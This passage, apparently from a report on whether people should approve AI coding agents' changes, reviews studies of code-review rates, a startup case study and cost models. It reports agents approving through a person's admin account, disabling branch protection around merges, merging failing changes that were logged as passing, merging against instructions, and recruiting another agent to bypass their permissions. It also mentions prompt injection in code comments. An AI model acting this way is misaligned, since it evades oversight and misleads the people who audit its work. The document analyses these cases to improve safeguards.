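*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined who was behind such records in 29,585 finished pull requests from five coding tools, most of them from April to September 2025. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Copilot, Cursor and Devin, but across all five tools, accounts that looked automated merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged.

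In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. The logs look the same whether a person told GitHub to merge the change automatically once the tests passed or an agent decided alone, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided by themselves.

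That limit holds only for agents with recognisable accounts. The study counted an account as human unless GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". If an agent merged a pull request with a developer's token, the study counted the merge as the developer's. The logs also don't show whether a reviewer checked the code carefully or spent 30 seconds on it before writing "looks good to me".

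### Agents behind a person's account at Bashi AI

Finding out whether an agent used a person's account requires a second record, from the agent's side. Manji (2026) had such a record for *Who Approved This?*. Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its clients' data, and wanted proof in its repository that someone other than the author had approved each change.

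The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, which had administrator rights. Some sessions wrote code. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and an orchestrator session carried out the merges. The team's rule for merging into `main` or `production` required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a check called `test`.

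The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, so Manji could search the transcripts for commands that approve or merge and match them to the GitHub events that followed. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts went back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

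After the team began working under the rule on 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues. Agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals. The account also made 317 merges, of which 310 trace back to agents' commands or scripts.

The rule stayed on without interruption from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies. All 263 had a valid approval and a passing check, but 71 (27%) had only approvals that a session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers of agent work. For these 57, agents had built the change and submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

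Manji decided on some of the 71 changes and had a session pass on those decisions, but left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so they can no longer be told apart. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but agents may have been involved in those approvals too. One engineer reported using agents to draft reviews, and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

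### Testing each merge against the record

The figure of 263 comes from a test that doesn't assume GitHub enforced the rule. For each merge, Manji used GitHub's records to do the following:

1. Take the last commit in the pull request.
2. Look for an approval that names this commit, comes from an account other than the author's and predates the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and GitHub must not have dismissed it.
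3. Among the runs of `test` on this commit that started before the merge, take the one that started last. It must have finished successfully before the merge.

A merge passes only if it meets both conditions. If a developer at the web shop approves the rename at 14:00, the agent pushes a fix at 14:05, and someone merges it at 14:10, the merge fails at step 2 because the approval is for the older commit. A check that starts after the merge doesn't count, even if it passes. The whole test took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it on a schedule.

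| Merges at Bashi AI, without the dependency bot | Total | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The figure in the top row is low because administrators could merge without approval at that stage, and usually did. The failures after 28 September are more instructive because by then the team meant to follow the rule.

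### Protection switched off around a merge

On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The next day, during urgent security repairs, a script began lifting the rule for administrators before each merge and restoring it immediately afterwards. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into `main` or `production` were made without approval. Thirteen of these were approved later, and the other four never were.

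Manji found changes to the protection settings in the transcripts, and all of them came from agent sessions. The account that the sessions used to give approvals could also suspend the approval requirement. An auditor would not have seen these changes on GitHub's settings page, which shows only the current settings. Manji had to reconstruct the earlier settings from the transcripts and the team's change log.

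### A failed check that a script read as passing

On 1 October, someone or something re-ran a failed test job, and the merge script then read each pull request's combined status instead of the `test` check on its last commit. The script treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. In three of them `test` had failed, and in the fourth it had not started. The change log recorded all four as passing.

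GitHub would have rejected these merges whatever the script's result if protection had been on, but it was off during the security repairs. The script now looks up the required check by name on the exact commit. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the four changes probably didn't cause the failure.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Agents often split a large change into a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one targets the branch of the one below. By 14 October, agents at Bashi AI had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, and only the bottom one targeted main. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each.

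The orchestrator then ran a single command that merged the upper seven pull requests from the top down in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it, so when the command reached that pull request, its approval was for an outdated commit and `test` had not run on the new one. Six of the seven merges therefore failed Manji's test. The checks for those six started between eight and eleven minutes later, and all passed.

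GitHub allowed these merges because the team had protected only `main` and `production`. The protection worked for the bottom pull request, which merged into `main`. GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the combined 1,325-line change, and the check passed before the merge.

Manji considers it reasonable to check only the combined change, and the team's rule allowed it. But a reviewer who has just approved eight parts may only glance at the whole. If the web shop wants evidence for every part, it has to extend its branch rules to the branches in the middle of a stack.

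### When the engineers thought review mattered

In a short private survey, Manji also asked the two engineers how they review. The first gave 3 out of 5 for reading and understanding every changed line, and the second gave 4. The first engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. An approval from this engineer means a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, though agents may have done most of the reading.

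Both engineers said review helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. The second mentioned trying boundary values. Review added little when they read the diff alone or reapproved an unchanged diff.

The first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should choose "Request changes" instead, which blocks the merge.

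### How much weight the study can bear

The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour before 28 September to 21.7 hours afterwards. The approval rule probably contributed, but in the same weeks the team also started merging pull requests one at a time, reorganised its tests and had one week with a backlog of 174 merges. The measurement also starts when an agent opens the pull request, which may be long before the code is ready for review. Despite the longer wait, the number of merges per week nearly tripled.

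The study's author, Manji, is also its subject. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and manages both engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped to analyse the data and write the paper. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the matching, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. Still, a company preparing for an audit has little to gain from exaggerating this weakness. The study covers only three people over a few weeks, too small a sample to establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a team can have a perfect approval record without being able to tell who decided.

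### Accounts for agents, approvals from people

If the project-management session had used its own account, GitHub would have shown 71 approvals by an agent. Those approvals might still have satisfied the rule because, as Manji points out, a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. A team therefore needs both separate accounts and a rule about whose approvals count.

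Code owners can provide that rule. The web shop could put this line in its code-owners file and require a code owner's approval for every merge into main:

```
* @shop-org/human-reviewers
```

The asterisk assigns every file to a team made up only of people. Without it, a pull request that touches only unowned files wouldn't need this approval. The shop could also do this in a ruleset, which since November 2025 has let administrators require approvals from chosen teams for chosen files (GitHub, 2025). Agents could still comment and review, but only a person's account could satisfy the requirement.

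Both versions fail if an agent has a team member's token. They also bring back the work that delegation removed. At Bashi AI, people would have had to approve about five more pull requests a day.

Manji also recommends recording whose decision an agent acted on. If the agent writes this record, it is only the agent's claim. A person's approval, given from an account that no agent can use, is better evidence. Bashi AI has not tested these measures, and its agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study ended.

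### When the code changes after approval

A person's approval can apply to code they never saw, unless the team has GitHub dismiss stale approvals. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub then saves the diff at the moment of approval and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. The diff can change when someone pushes new code or clicks "Update branch", or when a related pull request merges into main first.

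At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on about a quarter of the pull requests after 28 September. In 29 cases, the only new commit brought the branch up to date with main. Re-approving an unchanged diff takes little effort, but reviewers who do it often may start to approve automatically.

Under another option, someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. Suppose a colleague finds a bug in Copilot's rename, pushes a correction to the branch and then approves the pull request. Copilot is the pull request's author, so without this option the colleague's approval could count even though nobody else has seen the correction.

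The last-push option alone leaves older approvals in place. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team worries that someone might add unapproved content to an approved pull request. The web shop can use both settings. Neither would have shown the team at Bashi AI whether a person or a session was behind an account. For some of the 71 merges, Manji's account had also made the last push, which was a routine branch update. Manji has not tested whether GitHub would have counted that update as a push needing someone else's approval.

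### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

By default, GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to administrators. A team can extend the rules to them, as Bashi AI did, but an agent with an administrator's token can still switch the protection off. Agents therefore need accounts without administrator rights.

Ordinary write access also gives an agent more influence over a merge than a team might expect:

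- **It can remove an objection.** If a reviewer requests changes, anyone with write access can normally dismiss that review. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting, available since July, that limits this to chosen people, teams and apps.
- **It can report a check as passed.** Any account with write access can set the status of a check. The shop can choose the one app whose result GitHub should accept for its tests.

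Telling the agent to leave these things alone is a poor substitute. In August, a Claude Code session at Bashi AI merged two pull requests despite written instructions to do research and take no action. By October, the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only 3 were fully enforced by technical means, and 35 existed only as text.

### The person who asked for the change

GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for a pull request, so somebody else has to give the required one. Without this rule, a developer could assign the rename to Copilot and then approve it themselves, and the record would show an author and a reviewer even though only one person was involved.

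This works because GitHub has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If the developer uses Claude Code on a laptop instead, the pull request normally comes from the developer's own account, so the usual ban on approving one's own work applies. If Claude Code has a separate account, GitHub may have no record of who gave it the task. The developer's approval could count, so the shop needs its own rule that whoever requests a change must find another reviewer.

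The rule is also restrictive for small teams. A developer who works alone and requires one approval can't merge Copilot's work without changing or bypassing the requirement.

### When Copilot gives the approval

Since 1 September 2026, Copilot itself has been able to submit an approval that counts towards the required number, if administrators allow it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes this public preview, in which Copilot's reviewing feature also assesses whether each pull request is ready to approve. The assessment has no effect on merging.

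This is off by default, and administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. They can limit Copilot to certain file paths, so the web shop could let it approve changes to help pages but not to migrations. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and someone can then request another review.

A few days before the preview began, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including those by Copilot cloud agent. GitHub doesn't mention an exception that stops Copilot from approving them. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot might therefore both write the rename and approve it. A person would still have to mark the pull request ready and merge it, but could do both without reading the code.

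An agent can also influence the review of its own work by editing the reviewer's instructions. GitHub says Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, including files such as `AGENTS.md` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. If the shop allows Copilot to approve anything, it should exclude these files and the workflow folder from the paths Copilot may approve.

After this change, "approved" on GitHub can mean that a person read the code, that a person accepted an agent's findings, or that a program found no reason to object. Copilot's approval is less misleading than the 71 approvals at Bashi AI because it carries Copilot's name. But any of these approvals satisfies a rule that requires one. A team that wants a person's judgement has to require it explicitly, for example through code owners, and Manji suggests that the team also write down what its reviewers' approvals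 mean.

Anthropic uses automated approvals too. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company logs the reasoning behind each one and has people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. For some codebases, it accepts only human approval. Logged reasoning gives a later investigator more information than GitHub's four fields, although an agent's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

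### When one agent asks another to act

Separate accounts with narrow permissions don't fully contain an agent that can talk to other agents. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an incident-response agent that investigates alerts and sometimes writes a fix. Its only permissions were to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs, so it could not deploy anything.

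After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude instance over the company's Slack without anyone telling it to. It got around the limits on its own account by asking this second agent, which could write code and had the necessary access, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt before the fix went through.

Clinton concludes that an agent's boundary must include the other agents it can reach, and that a team should define that boundary by access and actions instead of instructions. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include a date or any detail of what the reviewer noticed.

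The web shop could face a smaller version of this problem if an agent that reads its server logs can also comment on pull requests. Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access, so the shop should give the log-reading agent an account without write access. If that agent posts through a developer's account instead, Copilot will treat its comment as the developer's request and may start changing code.

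## Whether a person at the gate catches harmful changes

The argument for making an agent's change wait for a person has three premises:

1. Some of the effects that a change triggers are costly or impossible to undo.
2. A person who has to agree beforehand would stop enough of the harmful ones.
3. The harm this prevents outweighs the delay and the reviewers' time.

The first premise is true of only some automations. Deleting the web shop's orders database or leaking its cloud key can do lasting harm, but a test run on a throwaway database without access to secrets leaves nothing to undo.

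Whether the second premise holds depends on what the approver has to decide. Someone who approves a pull request decides whether the code is correct. Someone who starts an agent's CI run, or allows a command on a laptop, decides whether the code may run. Someone who reviews a deployment job decides whether the change should take effect now. A person can be good at one of these decisions and poor at another. Most of the research concerns the first two.

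### How often a person looks

Most pull requests by AI agents from 2025 show no sign that a person looked at them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, the same collection in which Ghaleb counted workflow edits. They found no recorded review on 61.4%, reviews only by AI agents on about 23%, and some participation by a person on 15.9%.

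Like Soualhi and Suleiman's counts, these figures miss silent reviews. They also count a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

People don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular, though. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the change or may only have seen that a check failed.

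AI tools do some of the reviewing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found AI reviews on 248,641 (8.8%) of the 2.83 million agent pull requests they identified on public GitHub up to April 2026. On 208,145 of those, at least one review came from the product that had written the code. The reviews usually began within minutes. The study covered only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed some of these changes too.

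Review habits may have changed since 2025. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. But they also found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

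### What developers say about their own approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents about how they supervise their agents. The researchers recruited developers in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The sample isn't representative of all developers.

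Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, used by 63%. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

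Developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So a developer may read every line of the web shop's rename and still allow a command that runs its migration on the wrong database. However, developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve changes to CI, deployment or database settings without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

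Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Only 46 developers hadn't heard of such a problem, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

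The survey is based on people's own accounts of their habits. It doesn't show how often approving a command without studying it led to harm, and doing so can be sensible when the command is familiar and low-risk.

### Approving by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That rate alone is weak evidence that they miss harmful commands, because most prompts probably concern harmless ones. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

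In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how practitioners make permission decisions, participants similarly described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A team therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its developers trust the agent.

Approval prompts can leave out what a person needs to know to catch a harmful change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, and links 105 of them to the way people reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Clicking the button that starts an agent's CI run likewise allows whatever code the run executes.

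Code reviewers may also become less attentive. For *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, using 11,429 reviews from the same collection as Duma and colleagues. They sorted each person's reviews by order and compared the first tenth with the last:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
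| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, and approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers have to explain a request for changes but not an approval, so anyone who approves more will tend to write less. The agents were also updated in 2025. If their code improved, approving more of it was reasonable, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same effect of experience after allowing for date and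 change size, but it uses the same data, so it isn't independent support.

Agarwal and colleagues found human review becoming more common, which they regard as the opposite of this trend. Both trends could be real, because a project can start sending every agent pull request to a person while reviewers spend less effort on each one.

### How many harmful changes reviewers catch

Measuring how much harm a reviewer stops requires knowing in advance which changes are harmful. Anthropic ran such a test on permission prompts, and the developer site Hyrax gives the results. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

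Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test also covered commands an agent runs while working, which people see far more often than deployment requests. But the gap is so wide that the classifier would still be ahead after correcting for a fairly large bias. The comparison is also the most direct evidence that people get worse at catching harmful actions as prompts accumulate.

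Adding a person after the classifier might not help much. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers had caught 13.6% of those too, the total stopped would have risen by about 16, from 937 to 953. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a command that the classifier misses may also look harmless to a person.

Researchers have also tested AI reviewers by planting defects in code. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several set-ups on eight cases, three times each. The weakest set-up in the comparisons found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and the best in 22. But three runs on the same case are not independent tests, and after Kwon corrected for this, none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show which set-up is best.

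Whether a reviewer catches a defect depends heavily on its kind. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed small Python functions with one planted bug each. It found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. When the correct behaviour depended on knowledge of the business, AI reviewers' results ranged from finding none of the bugs to finding all of them. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known ones. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the implementation correct, because the code was well written and nothing in it indicated which method was the convention.

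AI reviewers can also find faults that nobody planted. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) presents PRGuard, a tool that first names a possible vulnerability and then looks for evidence in the repository. The researchers used it to confirm twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five production repositories. Nobody knows how many the tool missed, so this result doesn't give a catch rate. The researchers also warn that a reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason, and the developer may then fix something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place.

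No matching figure exists for people who review agents' pull requests. Yu and colleagues counted approvals and Duma and colleagues counted reviews, but neither group knew which changes were faulty. A fair test would plant the same defects in ordinary-looking pull requests for human and AI reviewers, include those pull requests in a normal workload, and count both the defects caught and the false alarms.

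### The case for leaving inspection to agents

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that teams should stop requiring people to review routine changes. He says that developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so a team that requires human review gets either a growing queue or shallow reading. Shallow reading is worse than it appears, because the approvals still suggest that somebody checked the code.

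An AI reviewer can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a person often sees only the diff. It can also write a fix and run the tests, and it is equally thorough at any hour. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review each change and involving a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

The paper offers no new data. It relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems, not whether they can notice unreported faults in someone else's code. Anthropic's test of commands supports the argument better because the people in it performed badly at the same task reviewers have when a change is held for approval. If a team's reviewers stop one harmful change in seven, and the queue makes them less careful every week, keeping them as the only check is hard to defend.

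Despite the title, Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Migrating a live database would probably count as high-risk. The disagreement is therefore mostly about ordinary pull requests, and about whether people can reliably identify the changes that need approval.

### Blind spots, missing knowledge and responsibility

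A model that writes a certain kind of bug may also miss it when reviewing. Monperrus accepts this and recommends requiring several independent agents to agree, preferably ones based on different models. Most teams don't do this yet. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the reviewer was usually the same product as the author, and even two different products may run on the same model. They propose planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model or an unrelated one. The benefit of a second model is plausible but hasn't yet been measured.

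Prompt injection is another shared weakness. An instruction in a code comment can lead the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if nothing they can read contains the necessary fact. *The Specification as Quality Gate* also tried four models from three families, which again found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the bug and the model. The web shop's label printer is a similar problem, because its code was in another repository. The engineers at Bashi AI also found review most useful when they checked a change against something outside the diff.

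This supports human approval only if the approver has the missing knowledge. The developer who tried the rename's preview didn't know about the label printer, but somebody in the warehouse might have. A team can also write such facts down where agents will read them, which helps with every later change. But people often don't realise a fact needs writing down until a change conflicts with it.

Responsibility is a separate reason to involve a person. Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, and they present it as something for others to test. Practitioners in those sources claimed that reviewers pay more attention when they can't blame the AI, but this is opinion. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about being held responsible for code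 they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Naming an approver gives a company someone to question after a failure, but may not prevent it.

Reviewing also teaches people how their system works. Practitioners described a vicious circle in which shallow review leaves developers understanding the code less well, which makes their next review worse. Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change on demand, but accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming to replace it. If the practitioners are right, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong today may still be better prepared to repair the live shop next month, a benefit that a catch rate doesn't include.

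### Which question to put to a person

Tests and AI reviewers can do some of the checking for correctness, because they are good at catching familiar errors and don't get tired. A person adds most by checking whether the agent did what somebody wanted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

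People seem worst placed to judge whether code may run, at least when they are asked dozens of times a day and the prompt shows only a command. Refusing may not stop the agent either, since *Let the Agent Do It* notes that agents look for another way after a denial. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for a bad edit but comes too late for a deleted database. Removing secrets from the job is more dependable than relying on approval prompts or interruptions.

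Changes to workflow files are an exception. They are fairly rare, and a person who knows the shop's systems can recognise the address of the shared test database. A reviewer who sees only those changes is more likely to notice a problem than one who has to approve every push.

Whether a change should take effect now depends mostly on facts outside the code. The rename may be correct but still a bad idea on a Friday evening, during a sale, or while the only colleague who understands the migration is on holiday. In the web shop, the head of customer support can judge the timing better than an AI reviewer with access only to the repository. This question also comes up less often than permission prompts, and a dry-run plan can show the approver much of what would happen.

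People seem to respond differently when they can see what the agent is about to do. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. The 39% suggests that users read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure harm prevented, because they may reject a plan when they just prefer another approach. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

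None of these studies measured how many harmful deployments such an approval stops. The case for asking a person at this stage depends on what they know and how rarely they are asked. It is weakest when a tired reviewer sees only an "Approve and deploy" button, has no plan to read, and doesn't know what else uses the database.

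## What waiting costs, and which changes should wait

The third premise in the argument for making an agent's change wait is that waiting prevents enough harm to justify the delay and the reviewers' time. This depends a lot on where the change waits, because a deployment waits once, while an agent's pull request may wait after every push.

### The same 45 minutes, once or eight times

Suppose people at the web shop take 45 minutes on average to notice and answer an approval request, and the agent needs eight pushes before the rename passes its tests. If CI waits for approval after every push, the waits total six hours. If CI runs automatically and only the deployment needs approval, the wait is 45 minutes.

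The eight waits can't overlap because the agent needs the result of each run before it can write the next fix. Faster machines make little difference. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says a Claude model cut the median CI time from about 18 minutes to 6. A cut that size would save the shop 96 minutes over eight runs, but two waits for a person would use up nearly all of that.

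A six-hour delay takes up less than six hours of anyone's work. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each set of commits, eight approvals take 24 minutes, plus any time lost to the interruptions. An idle agent costs almost nothing, but the developer who asked for the rename has to keep coming back to it all day. If the change fixes a fault, customers live with that fault until the fix is deployed.

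The agent also gets no CI feedback until someone approves the change. If it waits after each push, it makes no progress, but if it carries on, it may build several more commits on a mistake that the first test run would have revealed.

Meanwhile, other people's changes reach main. Danjou, whose company sells merge queues (tools that update, test and merge pull requests in order), describes in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait* how main changes between the decision to merge and the merge itself. If the shop merges ten changes in an eight-hour day, about one will land during a 45-minute wait. At a hundred a day, about nine will. The agent may then have to update its branch and rerun the tests. The update can cancel an approval, which starts another wait. This may be part of the reason merging slowed down at Bashi AI.

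A long queue also tempts reviewers to save time by approving changes they haven't read. The hold then delays the team's work with very little benefit.

Some restrictions save time, though. SmolForge describes an experiment with six Codex agents working on separate features at once. All six drifted from their features to working out which version was live, who was in charge of production and whether another deployment was running. After the team took deployment rights away from the feature agents, three finished their tasks quickly and two produced changes ready to queue for release. The sixth agent, whose task was about releases, kept its rights. This is one team's anecdote, but the web shop's agent could easily waste time the same way if it had to coordinate its own releases.

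### When a hold pays

A team can compare the benefit and the cost with a simple rule. A hold pays when

```
p × q × L > c
```

- `p` is the chance that the change would do harm if nothing stopped it.
- `q` is the share of that harm that the reviewer stops and automated checks would have missed.
- `L` is the loss when the harm happens.
- `c` is the cost of the hold, including the delay.

Suppose 0.2% of the shop's deployments would do harm, each harmful one costs $50,000, and each approval costs $25 (15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour). Without review, the expected loss is $100 per deployment, so the hold breaks even if the reviewer stops a quarter of the harm. Stopping half would save the shop a net $25 per deployment, while stopping only a tenth would lose it $15.

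A `q` of one quarter is hard to reach. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people would have added little to what the classifier caught. If reviewers add as little to automated checks, `q` is only about 1.5%, and the hold saves $1.50. A reviewer who reads a dry-run plan and knows about the warehouse's label printer may do much better, but nobody has measured this for deployments.

A large enough potential loss can justify holding a change for review, even by a poor reviewer. Suppose the shop thinks an infrastructure change has a 0.02% chance of deleting the orders database, which would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $400, so a reviewer who would catch only a tenth of the destructive changes saves $40 per change on average. For a test run with no secrets and a throwaway database, `L` is close to zero, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't justify the hold.

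The shop will have to guess most of these numbers. If it made 500 deployments last year and one did serious harm, the estimated rate is 0.2%, but one such event would be unsurprising even if the true rate were several times higher or lower. The rule also counts only money and assumes that the shop can survive the loss, so a small company should be more cautious than the average suggests about a loss that could close it. I'd still rather a team argue about four rough numbers than about whether human review is good in general, because the team can then see which fact would change the decision.

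### More pull requests than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to review when the number of pull requests grows quickly. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

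The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
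| Only a person's approval, without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely that reviewers found twice as much time for careful reading.

Less human review didn't lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. This suggests that `q` was small for the changes that people stopped reviewing. But the company may have stopped reviewing its safest changes, and a count of reversals doesn't capture outages, leaked data or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He et al. claim only that they found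 no sudden fall in quality.

Among the reviews that remained, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't rework. The company chose which pull requests to label as AI-written, and those may have been harder to review in ways that adjusting for size didn't account for.

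Public projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among what it calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so some of the drop comes from newer projects. Half of these developers' work was already being merged without a formal review before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

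### At 30,000 merges a day

Daily merges to Anthropic's main repository grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Anthropic figures cited in GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, reports a much slower rise in its main repository, from about 30 merges on a peak weekday in early 2025 to 74 in April 2026.

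If a person spent just five minutes on each merge, the reviewing would take this long:

| | Merges a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|
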